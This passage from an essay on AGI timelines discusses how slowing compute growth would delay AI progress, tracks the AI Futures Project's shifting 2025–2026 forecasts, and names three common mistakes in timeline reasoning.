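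If growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon also halves, so the horizon doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven. To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method stays the same and only the computing power changes. The relationship was close to what the model requires, with some flattening among the biggest models. The researchers don't consider this check decisive because it covers only two families.

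They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, which grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI is further from the higher standard when the slowdown begins, so more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow period. This slowdown doesn't require anyone to run out of money, and it has no single obstacle that a company could offer a reward for removing.

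The result has two limits. First, the model assumes that algorithms improve only through computing power, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers rapidly improve AI without needing many more chips. Second, progress has since sped up. According to Todd, the time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. If it depended on computing power alone, computing power would have had to grow about 1.75 times as fast as before, and his figures show no such jump. Reinforcement learning seems to have added progress beyond what computing power explains. Another new method could do the same during a slowdown in computing power, but a forecaster can't count on one arriving then.

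Investors' caution could make the slowdown come sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars will build one generation of computers and see what it earns before they pay for the next. Each generation also takes longer to build as projects get larger. Spending in stages would be sensible even for a company that believed in AGI, and the higher interest rates of late 2026 are another reason to do it.

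### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. Its later forecasts show how much the dates can move in a short time. The group uses several milestones, which people often confuse with AGI:

- An **automated coder** is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
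- A **superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world without it.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, and can automate all white-collar work. This is closest to what most people mean by AGI, and goes beyond many definitions of it.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
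|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous programming | 2027, as the single most likely year |
| Around the start of 2026 | Autonomous programming | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

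Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported the postponement to the early 2030s, citing The Guardian, and gave 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculated that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that they now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

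The forecast dates then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that programming agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his standard for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent reliability, but he reduced that to one year after trying Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. His forecast therefore changed partly because he revised his judgement of how hard the goal is, which no graph of progress can settle.

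By August the group was looking for better evidence than time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that it was unclear whether any time horizon, however long, would be enough for an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how long the extra speed takes to double. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, for example, the extra speed is 100 percent.

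The biggest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. They extrapolated several measures and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

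This is the most serious evidence for very short timelines, because an AI that speeds up research raises the hazard rate for every obstacle at once. If it multiplied the rates in the earlier example by five, five hidden obstacles would take 3.3 years on average instead of 16.7. But some obstacles need experiments that take a fixed amount of time, however capable the AI is. If each of the five also required a year of observing AI at work in real companies, the average would be 8.3 years. The AI Futures forecast also depends heavily on one report about one company. Lifland and colleagues published the forecast quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they are calling for one.

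Forecasts that move this far in a year should have wide margins of error. A group that gave less than a 4 percent chance to what then happened had been too sure of its model, and it could be too sure again in the other direction. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast for AGI went from 50 years away to five in four years. Todd cites this fall but notes problems with the site's definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes opinion swinging towards longer timelines during 2025 and back in early 2026, while AI kept "gradually but relentlessly" getting more useful.

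### Three mistakes about timelines

Some forecasters cite an obstacle as evidence about when AGI will arrive without estimating how long the obstacle will last. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, gives AI's weakness on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as one of its reasons. The best scores on that test have since risen from 3 percent to 85, so this reason no longer holds. The prediction could still come true, since the post gives other reasons and 2030 is three years away. But even when the post was written, low scores could have supported a date only with some estimate of how fast they would rise. A forecaster who names an obstacle should also say how likely it is to last five years and why AGI can't be built without removing it.

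Optimists make a similar mistake when they treat incentives as a guarantee. In 2023 a reader who disagreed with Grunewald listed several limitations of language models, including short inputs, a lack of continual learning and agents, and slow progress in robotics. The reader wrote that these would take "years, if not months" to solve. Models can now read far longer inputs, and millions of people use AI agents, but continual learning is still unsolved and robotics still lags behind. A forecaster who assumed a rate of 0.6 per year for solving each of four independent problems should have expected only about a 59 percent chance of solving all four within three and a half years.

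The third mistake is to treat a winter as the end of progress. Suppose a funding crisis cut the hazard rate for an obstacle from 0.3 to 0.2 a year for six years, about the length of the second winter by its shortest dating. The chance that the obstacle survived those six years would rise from 17 to 30 percent, so it would still probably be gone by the end. AI kept improving through the second winter partly because ordinary computers were getting faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

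A winter now could do more damage than that one did, because progress depends much more on computing power that only AI companies are willing to buy. Todd thinks an economic crisis or a war over Taiwan could delay larger training runs by several years. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 would then expect it in the mid-2030s. A delay of several decades would require a much longer fall in funding, or an obstacle that researchers still couldn't overcome after funding recovered.
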